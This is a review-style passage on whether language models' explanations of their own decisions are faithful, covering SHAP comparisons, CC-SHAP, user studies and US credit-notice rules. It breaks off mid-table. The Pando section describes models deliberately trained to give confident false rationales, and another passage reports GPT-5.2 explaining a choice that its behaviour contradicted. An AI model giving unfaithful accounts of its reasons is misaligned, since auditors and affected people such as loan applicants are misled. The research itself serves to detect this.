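AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared what language models wrote about features with SHAP scores for the same models. They tested four small open models on three prediction tasks: whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether financial workers in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. The models had no training on these data. For each case, the models received the feature names and values and gave a probability.

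The researchers estimated SHAP scores for 250 cases per task. For each numerical feature, they calculated the correlation between its values and its scores. They classed the feature's influence as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Separately, they gave the model the feature's name and asked whether the feature's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. A second version of the question also asked for a short rationale.

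The percentages below give equal weight to each task, and the counts cover all 47 numerical features.

| Model | Agreement with SHAP, label only | Agreement with SHAP, label and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% (23 features) | 57.2% (27) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% (21) | 47.2% (21) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% (14) | 37.2% (16) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% (11) | 29.4% (14) |

Random guessing among three labels would agree about 33 per cent of the time, so two of the models did no better than chance when they gave only a label. The improvement from rationales depends on very few features, although AlMarri and colleagues call it consistent. Gemma matched four more features with rationales, and Llama matched 21 with or without them. Agreement fell in four of the 12 combinations of model and task.

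AlMarri and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the ordinary meaning of feature names, but they did not test this. A word such as "profit" has good associations, and a model may base its label on those associations rather than on how its predictions vary. The researchers suggest replacing the names with codes such as f₁ and f₂. But the names were the models' only information about what the numbers meant, so coded names would also change the predictions that the account is supposed to explain.

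*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its models judged whether two database records described the same thing and gave each attribute an influence score. When the researchers asked one model how it had produced the scores, it described a general rule. The rule gave positive scores to attributes on which the records differed and negative scores to those on which they agreed, with sizes based on general knowledge about which attributes matter. This rule needs no information about how the model reached its decision. But the model's description of it is also a self-report, so it may be wrong too.

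The wording of AlMarri and colleagues' question may explain some of the disagreement. They asked about a feature's impact on the task, not on the model's own predictions, so an answer could be correct about companies but wrong about how the model behaves. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. If higher profits lower the predicted risk of bankruptcy, the SHAP label is negative, but a model might answer "positive" because profits are good for the company.

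### Finding out which account is wrong

When the text and the scores disagree, the scores may be wrong. To save computation, AlMarri and colleagues estimated each case's scores from only four random orders of the features and a background of five typical cases, and they acknowledge that other settings could give different scores. Their three labels also miss some effects. If very low and very high values of a feature both raise the predicted risk, the correlation may be near zero, so the feature counts as neutral.

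The two accounts can also differ when both are right. In the lender's weighted sum, income has the largest weight, but the applicant's Shapley value for income, measured against average applicants, is zero. If a model with that formula wrote that income mattered most in its decisions, a simple comparison would record a disagreement even though both accounts are true.

A tester can settle many disputes with a perturbation test, but one run is not enough because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this variation as one reason why existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' self-explanations. The tester can average over many runs, though this takes more computation.

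*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that models make when they list the outside information they relied on. They can leave out information that influenced the answer (an omission) or list information that did not (a false attribution). For the refused applicant, an omission could hide the effect of her postcode, while a false attribution could lead her to fix something that made no difference. The study reports that training on counterfactuals, altered versions of the input, makes these lists more accurate.

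Some researchers instead take the influence scores as the standard. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models to name the word that an influence method ranks highest. It calls these target explanations "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful ones are unavailable. If the influence method picks the wrong word, the model learns to give it too, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

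### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoid asking the model which inputs mattered. Their measure, CC-SHAP, calculates which input words contributed to the answer and which contributed to the written explanation, then compares the two. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each input word's Shapley value for the answer, and divide it by the total of all the values, ignoring signs.
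2. Do the same for every word of the explanation, and average the results for each input word.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and three input words contribute to the refusal and to two possible explanations as follows:

| Input word | Refusal | Explanation A | Explanation B |
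|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Income | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Job | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CC-SHAP | | 0.98 | −0.09 |

Explanation A draws on the same inputs as the refusal, while B draws mainly on income.

CC-SHAP doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this an advantage, because nobody has to interpret the text. But if a decision depended heavily on the word "debt" in the input, the explanation "Your debt played no part in this decision" probably would too, so a false explanation could score well. Parcalabescu and Frank say they measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

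They tested 11 language models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. In their main results, which cover three of the tasks, average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The highest came from GPT-2, an old and weak model, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing. Versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral trained for conversation usually scored higher than the versions without that training, and model size made no clear difference.

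Existing tests of written explanations gave widely different results for the same model. On one task, LLaMA 2-7B passed between 1 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank later applied CC-SHAP to models that also accept images. The image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. In a case like Agarwal's, a model could therefore write about the X-ray in detail after making little use of it for the diagnosis.

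Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP and six other measures on models whose correct explanations they knew. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should rate the Berlin explanation as more faithful than the London one. All seven measures often did no better than chance, though those with a continuous score, like CC-SHAP, distinguished the explanations better than those with a yes-or-no result. In the main experiments, they made the edits through the prompt and used prepared explanations, so the results may differ for explanations that models write themselves.

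### Pando: models with a planted rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, also built models whose decision rules they knew, and controlled whether the models' explanations of those rules were true. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or breaches of a safety policy. Each case had ten named features, and each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of them.

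The researchers trained a third of the copies to give true rationales, such as "yes, because logging = Off", and another third to give confident but false rationales that named only features outside the real rule. They trained the rest to give decisions without rationales.

An automated auditor then tried to work out each copy's rule from ten cases and the copy's decisions on them. In most versions of the test, it also received either the copy's own rationales for those cases or the output of one interpretability method, a tool that examines the inside of the model. One language model proposed a rule, and a second applied it to 90 other cases. The table shows the percentage of the copy's decisions that the auditor predicted correctly.

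| Information besides the ten examples | True rationales | No rationales | False rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own rationale | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a related method) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Four other interpretability methods | 70.7–73.5 | 73.3–74.9 | 74.9–75.5 |

When the rationales were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When they were false or missing, the two gradient-based methods did best, improving on the examples alone by about three to five percentage points. The 90 per cent margins of error are about two points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

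The false rationales lowered the auditor's score by only about two points, probably because it could check them against the ten examples. They had a clearer effect on which features it named, which Zhong and colleagues measured with F1, a score that falls when the auditor misses features in the rule or adds features outside it. With the model's rationales, F1 was 80.5 per cent when they were true and 56.2 per cent when they were false. With relevance patching, it was about 76 per cent in both conditions. A loan applicant cannot compare her letter with other people's decisions, so a false rationale could mislead her more than it misled the auditor.

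The other tools failed because their scores depended mostly on which feature they were measuring rather than on whether the rule used it. One of them, the logit lens, converts a network's intermediate states into word predictions. The feature's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used the feature explained only another 2 per cent. For relevance patching, the feature's identity explained 3 per cent and whether the rule used it explained another 56 per cent.

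Zhong and colleagues argue that many evaluations of interpretability methods overlook how much a tester could learn by asking. If a model readily describes its rule, a tool that recovers the same rule has added nothing. They call this the elicitation confounder, and they give a limit on what a tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I)

Here D is the set of example decisions, V is the model's rationale and W is the tool's output. A is the best accuracy possible with the information in brackets, and I is the information that W adds about a new decision when D, V and the new case are known. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the predictions, however accurate its output is. If I is 0.005 nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69), the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most five percentage points.

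The main experiment doesn't measure this gain directly, because each auditor received either the rationales or a tool's output. It shows which is more useful alone. Its main results don't include LIME or SHAP. A small model trained to follow a decision tree is also much simpler than most real models. As with other synthetic tests, the tools' failures are therefore more likely to carry over to real models than the good results for gradients.

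### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Most language models are not specially trained to give true or false reasons. Researchers often test how informative their explanations are by checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare models' own accounts with influence scores put into words. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A fourth, GPT-5 mini, tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

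| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influence scores reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The models' accounts were therefore better than the influence scores in some cases and worse in others, depending on when the models wrote them and how much text the scores covered. But much of the benefit came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other models by an average of 18.2 points.

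Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made yes-or-no judgements, for instance about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in at most two features. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

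gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Using the models' reasoning traces (the working they write before an answer) instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion. Random variation in the answers accounted for only part of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, for example, the gain was 35 per cent, and a perfect predictor could have reached 91 per cent.

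Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This lowered the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. If so, the advantage is small. The gain for the Qwen 3 models was 34.2 per cent with their own explanations and 31.2 per cent with other models', so an outsider could provide nearly all the benefit.

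The evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether the answer changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within the Qwen 3 family, but no clear trend among the commercial models.

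In their tests, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. One came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

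## Do people understand the explanations, and do they decide better?

Hong and Roth, like Mayne and colleagues, used language models as readers when they measured how informative an explanation was. Human readers may skip a table or misread a chart, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation works for people have to try it on people. They can measure four outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Loan example |
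|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Participants rate a statement such as "I understand how the model works" | The refused applicant ticks "agree" |
| Tested understanding | Participants predict the model's output for new cases, or after a change to one case | She says whether repaying £3,000 would get her the loan |
| Trust | Participants rate their trust in a prediction, or researchers count how often they follow it | A loan officer accepts the model's refusal |
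| Quality of decisions | Researchers compare participants' decisions with the right ones | The officer approves people who go on to repay |

The four outcomes can diverge, and so can two measures of the same outcome. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, cite work by Spillner and colleagues in which people's ratings of their own trust did not match how much they relied on the system. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 publications on user studies and sorted the measures they found into six categories. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, complains that even studies with similar goals measure the effects of explanations differently. Two papers that both report better understanding may therefore have measured different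 things.

Tests of understanding should also include plenty of the model's errors and report the results for them separately. Otherwise, participants can score well without using the explanations. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and participants know the right answers, anyone who assumes the model is always right will predict 90 of its outputs correctly but miss all ten errors. Participants in the experiment behind *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) similarly expected the AI to be mostly correct, and they found explanations more helpful when it was wrong. The paper proposes that people project their own beliefs onto an AI, as they do with other people, and revise them in light of the explanation. A mathematical version of this theory matched how well participants predicted the AI, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

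### Adding a text to the plot

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether people find plots easier to understand with a text beside them. The 128 participants, recruited online in August 2026, saw one plot for each of seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The plots came from five kinds of explanation method, such as SHAP, LIME and heatmaps. Participants saw each plot twice, once alone and once with an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background information. Each time, they rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 5.

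| Rating | Plot alone | Plot and text | Estimated gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

The gains are fairly robust but modest, and the median answer was 4 with or without the text. The 75 participants who passed both attention checks and a question about honesty had slightly larger gains. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o gave gains of 0.43 and 0.30. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than regular users. The SHAP beeswarm plot had the lowest rating for understanding without a text, 3.11, and adding a text raised it by 0.41.

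Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the plots. Participants who misread a chart or believed a mistake in the text could still have agreed that they understood the model. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that text that sounded logical may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

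The texts also went beyond helping participants read the plots, because GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to mention any improvements in accuracy reported by the original studies. The text about circuit boards ended with the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and faulty boards, from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Participants who saw only the plot did not get this information. Circuit boards showed the largest gain in felt understanding, 0.53, and one of the two largest gains in trust. Reading that a system works well gives people a reason to trust it even if they don't understand the plot.

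Truss and colleagues attribute 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust to the gain in felt understanding, but this does not show that understanding caused the trust. Each outcome was a single rating, and participants who simply liked a text may have rated it higher on both. Participants also saw both versions, so they could guess which one the researchers favored. The gain in felt understanding also depended on which version they saw first.

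The most important gap is that Truss and colleagues did not compare trust in correct predictions with trust in wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the extra quarter of a point in trust was justified.

### Narratives that hide a bad forecast

Lukassen and colleagues measured task performance instead of relying on ratings, but their readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, then acted as judges. They made 2,730 judgements over five experiments and 60 test weeks. The judges always had the household's data and the SHAP scores, and the main comparison was between judgements made with and without a narrative.

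| Task | Correct without narrative (%) | Correct with narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when its main inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a normal week's forecast as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
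| Recognise a corrupted week's forecast as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

For the corrupted weeks, the researchers made the household's recorded past consumption far too low in the cold season and far too high in the warm season, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. The narratives described the resulting scores faithfully, but they made the absurd inputs sound sensible. The judges called 70 per cent of the corrupted forecasts reliable without a narrative and 85 per cent with one. The narratives also made them accept more of the normal forecasts, but only slightly.

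The results for the other tasks are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. None of the differences was statistically significant, but three of the four favoured the narratives, and the margins of error were wide enough to include a useful benefit. With so few test weeks, the lack of a significant improvement is weak evidence that the narratives didn't help.

Lukassen and colleagues also argue that the mere presence of a narrative raises confidence. In the second experiment, judges given a narrative about a different week had an average confidence of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for those given the right narrative and 3.81 for those given none. But the difference between having the wrong narrative and having none narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the scores and the model's accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence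 either. The evidence from the corrupted weeks is much stronger.

It is hard to say how people would have done. Lukassen and colleagues think the harm might be greater for people, who are usually more susceptible to fluent writing. But a loan applicant, unlike a language model, may need help to read a list of nine scores, so a narrative could also do her more good than it did these judges.

### Do people decide better?

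Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, which found that explanations improved people's performance. The effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation, the task and the person's expertise. Several individual studies found no such improvement. According to Lukassen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without making the human-AI team more accurate. Jesus and colleagues found that people decided less accurately with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone.

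Whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the comparison. For example, loan officers might make the right decision 70 per cent of the time on their own, 80 per cent when they see the model's prediction, and 79 per cent when they see the prediction with an explanation. Officers who see both do nine points better than officers working alone, but that gain comes entirely from the prediction, and adding the explanation lowers accuracy by one point. Measuring what the explanation adds therefore requires a comparison with people who see the prediction without it.

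Explanations have helped some experts perform better. Truss and colleagues report that heatmaps improved performance in experiments by Senoner and colleagues on factory inspection and medical images. For circuit boards, the share of defects that inspectors found rose from 82 to 93 per cent, with no loss of speed. One likely reason is that inspectors can check what the heatmap highlights. If it marks a connector, they can look at the board to see whether a part is missing. A loan officer who reads that existing debt scored −0.14 has no similar way to check whether the applicant will repay.

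### Text, conversation or buttons

The form of an explanation seems to matter less than one might expect. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use. It would have grouped job-seekers by whether their chances of finding work were high, medium or low, which would have affected how much support they received. All participants saw the same flow chart, which followed a fictional job-seeker through the process. Ten read comments on the chart, ten heard the researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked buttons on a web page to reveal the comments.

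Participants then had to explain how the algorithm would handle a new case and why it would treat two similar job-seekers differently. Schmude and colleagues analysed the answers for six signs of understanding from educational research, such as applying what one has learned or taking another perspective. The form of the explanation had only a limited effect on these signs, but participants who read a text met more and deeper obstacles than the other groups. A car mechanic said he found it easier when someone explained things to him, because he could ask questions until he understood. Of the 20 people in the other two groups, only one would have preferred a text.

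The people in the conversation group talked more, and they empathised and reflected on themselves more often, but this may have had little to do with the conversation. Going by the ages listed in the paper, they were on average about 17 years older than the readers. Three of the ten were looking for work, compared with none of the readers, and Schmude and colleagues noticed that job-seekers tended to respond with empathy. With ten people per group, such differences can easily produce a false effect or hide a real one. The study also partly measured memory, because participants could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas an applicant can keep her letter and reread it.

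*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations in words with explanations in symbols in a larger experiment. The researchers asked 160 online workers to rate a search assistant's answers to ten questions. Most answers came with a source, a statement of the system's confidence and, where relevant, a warning about the answer's limitations. Some workers read the confidence and the warning as sentences, while others saw signal bars like a phone's for the confidence and a warning box for the limitations. The researchers deliberately made some answers and explanations wrong.

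On average, workers found the answers equally useful with visual and text explanations. They rated the visual form higher when the explanations were accurate and the text higher when they were faulty. This reversal is weak evidence because the overall difference between the forms was negligible, and it concerns ratings of usefulness, not tested understanding. It also comes from explanations of search results, which are much simpler than a chart of influence scores.

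More worryingly, the workers gave answers with planted errors or a one-sided view about the same ratings for factuality, completeness and fairness as good answers. Some sources did not support the answer at all, but no worker mentioned this in their comments. Some workers even praised faulty explanations for encouraging critical thinking. Usefulness ratings were highest when there was no explanation, perhaps because explanations take effort to read or make people more critical.

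### Faith in numbers

Numbers can impress people who do not understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which two groups, one with a background in AI and one without, compared three ways for an AI agent to explain its actions: sentences that gave reasons, sentences that gave no reasons, and bare numbers. The numbers were Q-values, an agent's estimates of how much reward each possible action will lead to.

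Both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background associated them with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully make sense of them. People without that background could not understand the numbers and took this as a sign of intelligence. The explanations in this experiment were not meant to deceive, but the paper points out that someone could use manipulated numbers to win trust in the same way. The refused applicant's table, with its scores to two decimal places, may therefore seem more authoritative to her than the same claims written as a sentence.

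Experienced users have this problem too. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) reports that Kaur and colleagues found data scientists misusing and over-relying on explanations from tools such as SHAP. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanations too much, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people tend to take SHAP's plots at face value, and that developers accept an explanation more readily when it fits their existing beliefs about their model. These accounts are brief and second-hand, but they are consistent with how Krishna and colleagues' participants chose between conflicting methods. A developer who misreads a plot can mislead everyone who relies on her account of it.

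### Does an explanation have to be less faithful to be understood?

Phillips and colleagues saw a tension between accuracy and meaningfulness, and there is a good case for leaving some detail out of explanations. Truss and colleagues' participants felt they understood the crowded beeswarm plot least. Several readers in the Austrian study commented on the amount of text. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that overly complex explanations can make people distrust outputs that would have helped them.

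The same paper warns that a convincing but poorly chosen explanation can lead people to follow a flawed output. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares algorithms that build readable models with one curve per feature, and finds that they can lead to different conclusions about whether the same data contain racial bias. Models that use fewer features look simpler but can hide such a bias.

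An explanation can hide things in the same way. Suppose a lender's model refuses someone, and the scores against her are −0.05 for debt, −0.04 for time in her job, −0.03 for income and −0.02 for each of eight features that describe her neighbourhood. The lender could send her one of three explanations:

| Explanation | What she reads | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All 11 scores | Nothing, if she reads them all |
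| Top three | Debt, time in job, income | The neighbourhood, which counted −0.16 in total |
| Grouped | Neighbourhood −0.16, debt −0.05, time in job −0.04, income −0.03 | Which facts about the neighbourhood counted |

The second explanation is misleading even if every sentence in it is true, because it omits the neighbourhood, which counted for more than the three listed reasons together. The grouped explanation is only one line longer and leaves out much less that matters. So the lender can shorten the explanation without making it misleading if it chooses well what to merge and what to omit.

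Experiments with people show that faithfulness and understandability do not always conflict. Schmude and colleagues gave all three groups the same information, yet the group that read it had more trouble with it. Truss and colleagues kept the plot when they added text, so people felt they understood more without anything being removed. But neither team varied how much detail the explanation contained, so neither experiment can show what happens when a lender cuts eight features from an explanation.

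To find out, researchers could give each version of the letter to a different group and ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. Some would differ from the first applicant in debt or income, and others only in where they lived. If leaving out the small scores just removes clutter, people with the top-three letter should predict at least as well as the others for both kinds of applicant. If it misleads them, they should predict well when debt or income differs but badly when only the place of residence does. Asking people how well they feel they understand the letter could not distinguish these possibilities, because they do not know what was left out.

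### How to show that trust rises only when the model is right

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and loan officers follow 80 per cent of its right predictions and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They make 68 correct decisions, 64 by following a right prediction and 4 by rejecting a wrong one. If an explanation leads them to follow 90 per cent of both right and wrong predictions, they make 74 correct decisions, even though they reject only 2 wrong predictions instead of 4.

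Researchers therefore have to measure trust separately for right and wrong predictions. Let

ΔR = share of right predictions followed with the explanation − share followed without it

ΔW = share of wrong predictions followed with the explanation − share followed without it

If ΔR is above zero and ΔW is zero or below, an explanation raises trust only when the model is right. In the example, both are 10 percentage points. If we count calling a forecast reliable as following it, Lukassen and colleagues' language models had a ΔR of 3.3 points for the normal weeks and a ΔW of 15 points for the corrupted ones.

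A convincing study would also need the following:

- The researchers know the right decision in every case, and participants cannot guess from the order or the subject which predictions are wrong.
- They assign participants at random to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its explanation, or the prediction with an explanation that belongs to another case. The last group shows whether any text or chart would have had the same effect.
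- Participants make actual decisions, ideally with something at stake, as well as rating their trust.
- There are enough wrong predictions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in how often people follow them, each group has to make nearly 400 independent judgements of wrong predictions. If each person judges several cases, the total has to be larger.

If half the predictions in a study are wrong, participants will soon learn to distrust the model, which they would not do if it were right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers can keep the error rate realistic by recruiting many people and showing each of them only a few errors.

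Even a well-designed study will find no benefit if the explanations look the same for right and wrong predictions. A radiologist has reason to doubt a diagnosis when the heatmap highlights the hospital's watermark, but a loan officer has no such reason when the explanation lists ordinary features that each affect the prediction in a plausible direction. For such cases, Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning, which readers should see before the narrative, when the input is unlike the training data. They also mention designs that make people think before they accept an answer, which Buçinca and colleagues have studied. Researchers could test both by adding groups to the same experiment.

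The refused applicant needs a different version of the test because she does not choose whether to follow the prediction. Researchers could include some mistaken refusals and compare how often people contest those with how often they contest correct ones. They could also ask people what they would change before applying again, make those changes in the data and rerun the model to see whether they would get the loan.

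## What must a lender show about the reasons it gives for a refusal?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that takes "adverse action" against a consumer to give its principal reasons. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, refusing to raise a credit limit and worsening the terms of an existing account. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

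Congress passed the law long before lenders used black-box models, but it narrows several choices that researchers have left open, such as whom to compare the applicant with.

### Accurate reasons, but no "how or why"

The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, as quoted in the BankersOnline forum thread *reg b adverse action*, a lender may not just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

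The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For a lender that uses a scoring system, this means three things:

- it may name only factors that the system scored;
- it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason;
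- it must name the real factor even if nobody can see what it has to do with creditworthiness (the CFPB's example is "age of automobile").

A lender's reasons must therefore accurately describe how the model made its decision, even if the model is wrong about the world. A lender can't replace a strange reason with a sensible one, as language models did when they wrote letters from SHAP scores that conflicted with common sense.

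The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also doesn't have to give the size of each effect or identify the comparison group. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, so a notice that reads "savings, income" could be enough. But the applicant will assume that every factor on the notice counted against her, so "credit history" is a false reason if her credit history helped her.

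The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If the applicant passed the scoring model and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must be the ones the officer considered, and influence scores for the model are irrelevant. If her score was borderline and an officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender refused her automatically under a fixed rule, for instance because of a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. A list of the key factors behind a credit score, which a different law may also require, does not meet the duty to explain the refusal.

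### Which applicants to compare her with

The official interpretation gives two example methods for selecting reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results to either of these.

The lender's earlier weighted sum, which gave one applicant 0.56 when she needed 0.60, shows how much this matters. In the table below, people who only just passed average 0.6 for income, 0.7 for credit history, 0.5 for savings and 0.5 for account age, so their average score is exactly 0.60.

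| Factor | Against all applicants | Against people who only just passed | Against all approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Credit history | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Savings | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Account age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

Savings is the first reason under both of the CFPB's example methods, but income is a second reason only in the comparison with people who barely passed. That comparison also has the clearest meaning, because its values add up to exactly the 0.04 by which the applicant missed the loan.

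Comparing her with all approved applicants, many of whom were far above the pass mark, isn't one of the two examples. It produces the same two reasons as comparing her with people who just passed, but in the opposite order, so a lender that sends only one reason would name a different factor depending on the comparison it used. It is hard to say whether the results are "substantially similar", since the interpretation includes no measure of similarity.

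### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it withdrew this guidance in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. A final rule in 2026 then removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. The rule kept the duty to notify applicants and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues consider the statute's requirements and the official interpretation of notices unaffected.

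A lender that uses a black-box model therefore still owes the applicant accurate reasons, although the guidance that applied this duty to algorithms is gone. The original purposes of the notices also still apply. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and be able to correct errors in their records. A notice that replaces the real reason with a harmless one serves neither purpose.

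### A procedure from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe how a lender could select its reasons when the model is too complex to read. They worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

1. The lender combines features that measure nearly the same thing into one factor. For example, the number of recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see someone's credit record) and the number of recent credit card inquiries become "inquiries".
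2. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. It divides the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference profile among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference profile as the baseline.
4. It names the factors with the largest contributions.

The output here is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated chance of default. Log-odds are zero when p is 50 per cent and negative when p is lower.

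A lender that uses a single profile as the baseline doesn't have to average over other people, so it can calculate each factor's contribution exactly. Five factors require only 32 runs of the model, and Nair and colleagues consider up to 20 factors manageable. Exact scores have none of the random variation that made some LIME and SHAP estimates change sign between runs.

They tried the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with a neural network that used ten features. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 25 per cent. The reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, has an estimated chance of 1.6 per cent. The table shows each factor's contribution for two refused applicants, with its share of the total difference in brackets.

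| Factor | Applicant with a 29.4% chance of default | Applicant with an 85.8% chance of default |
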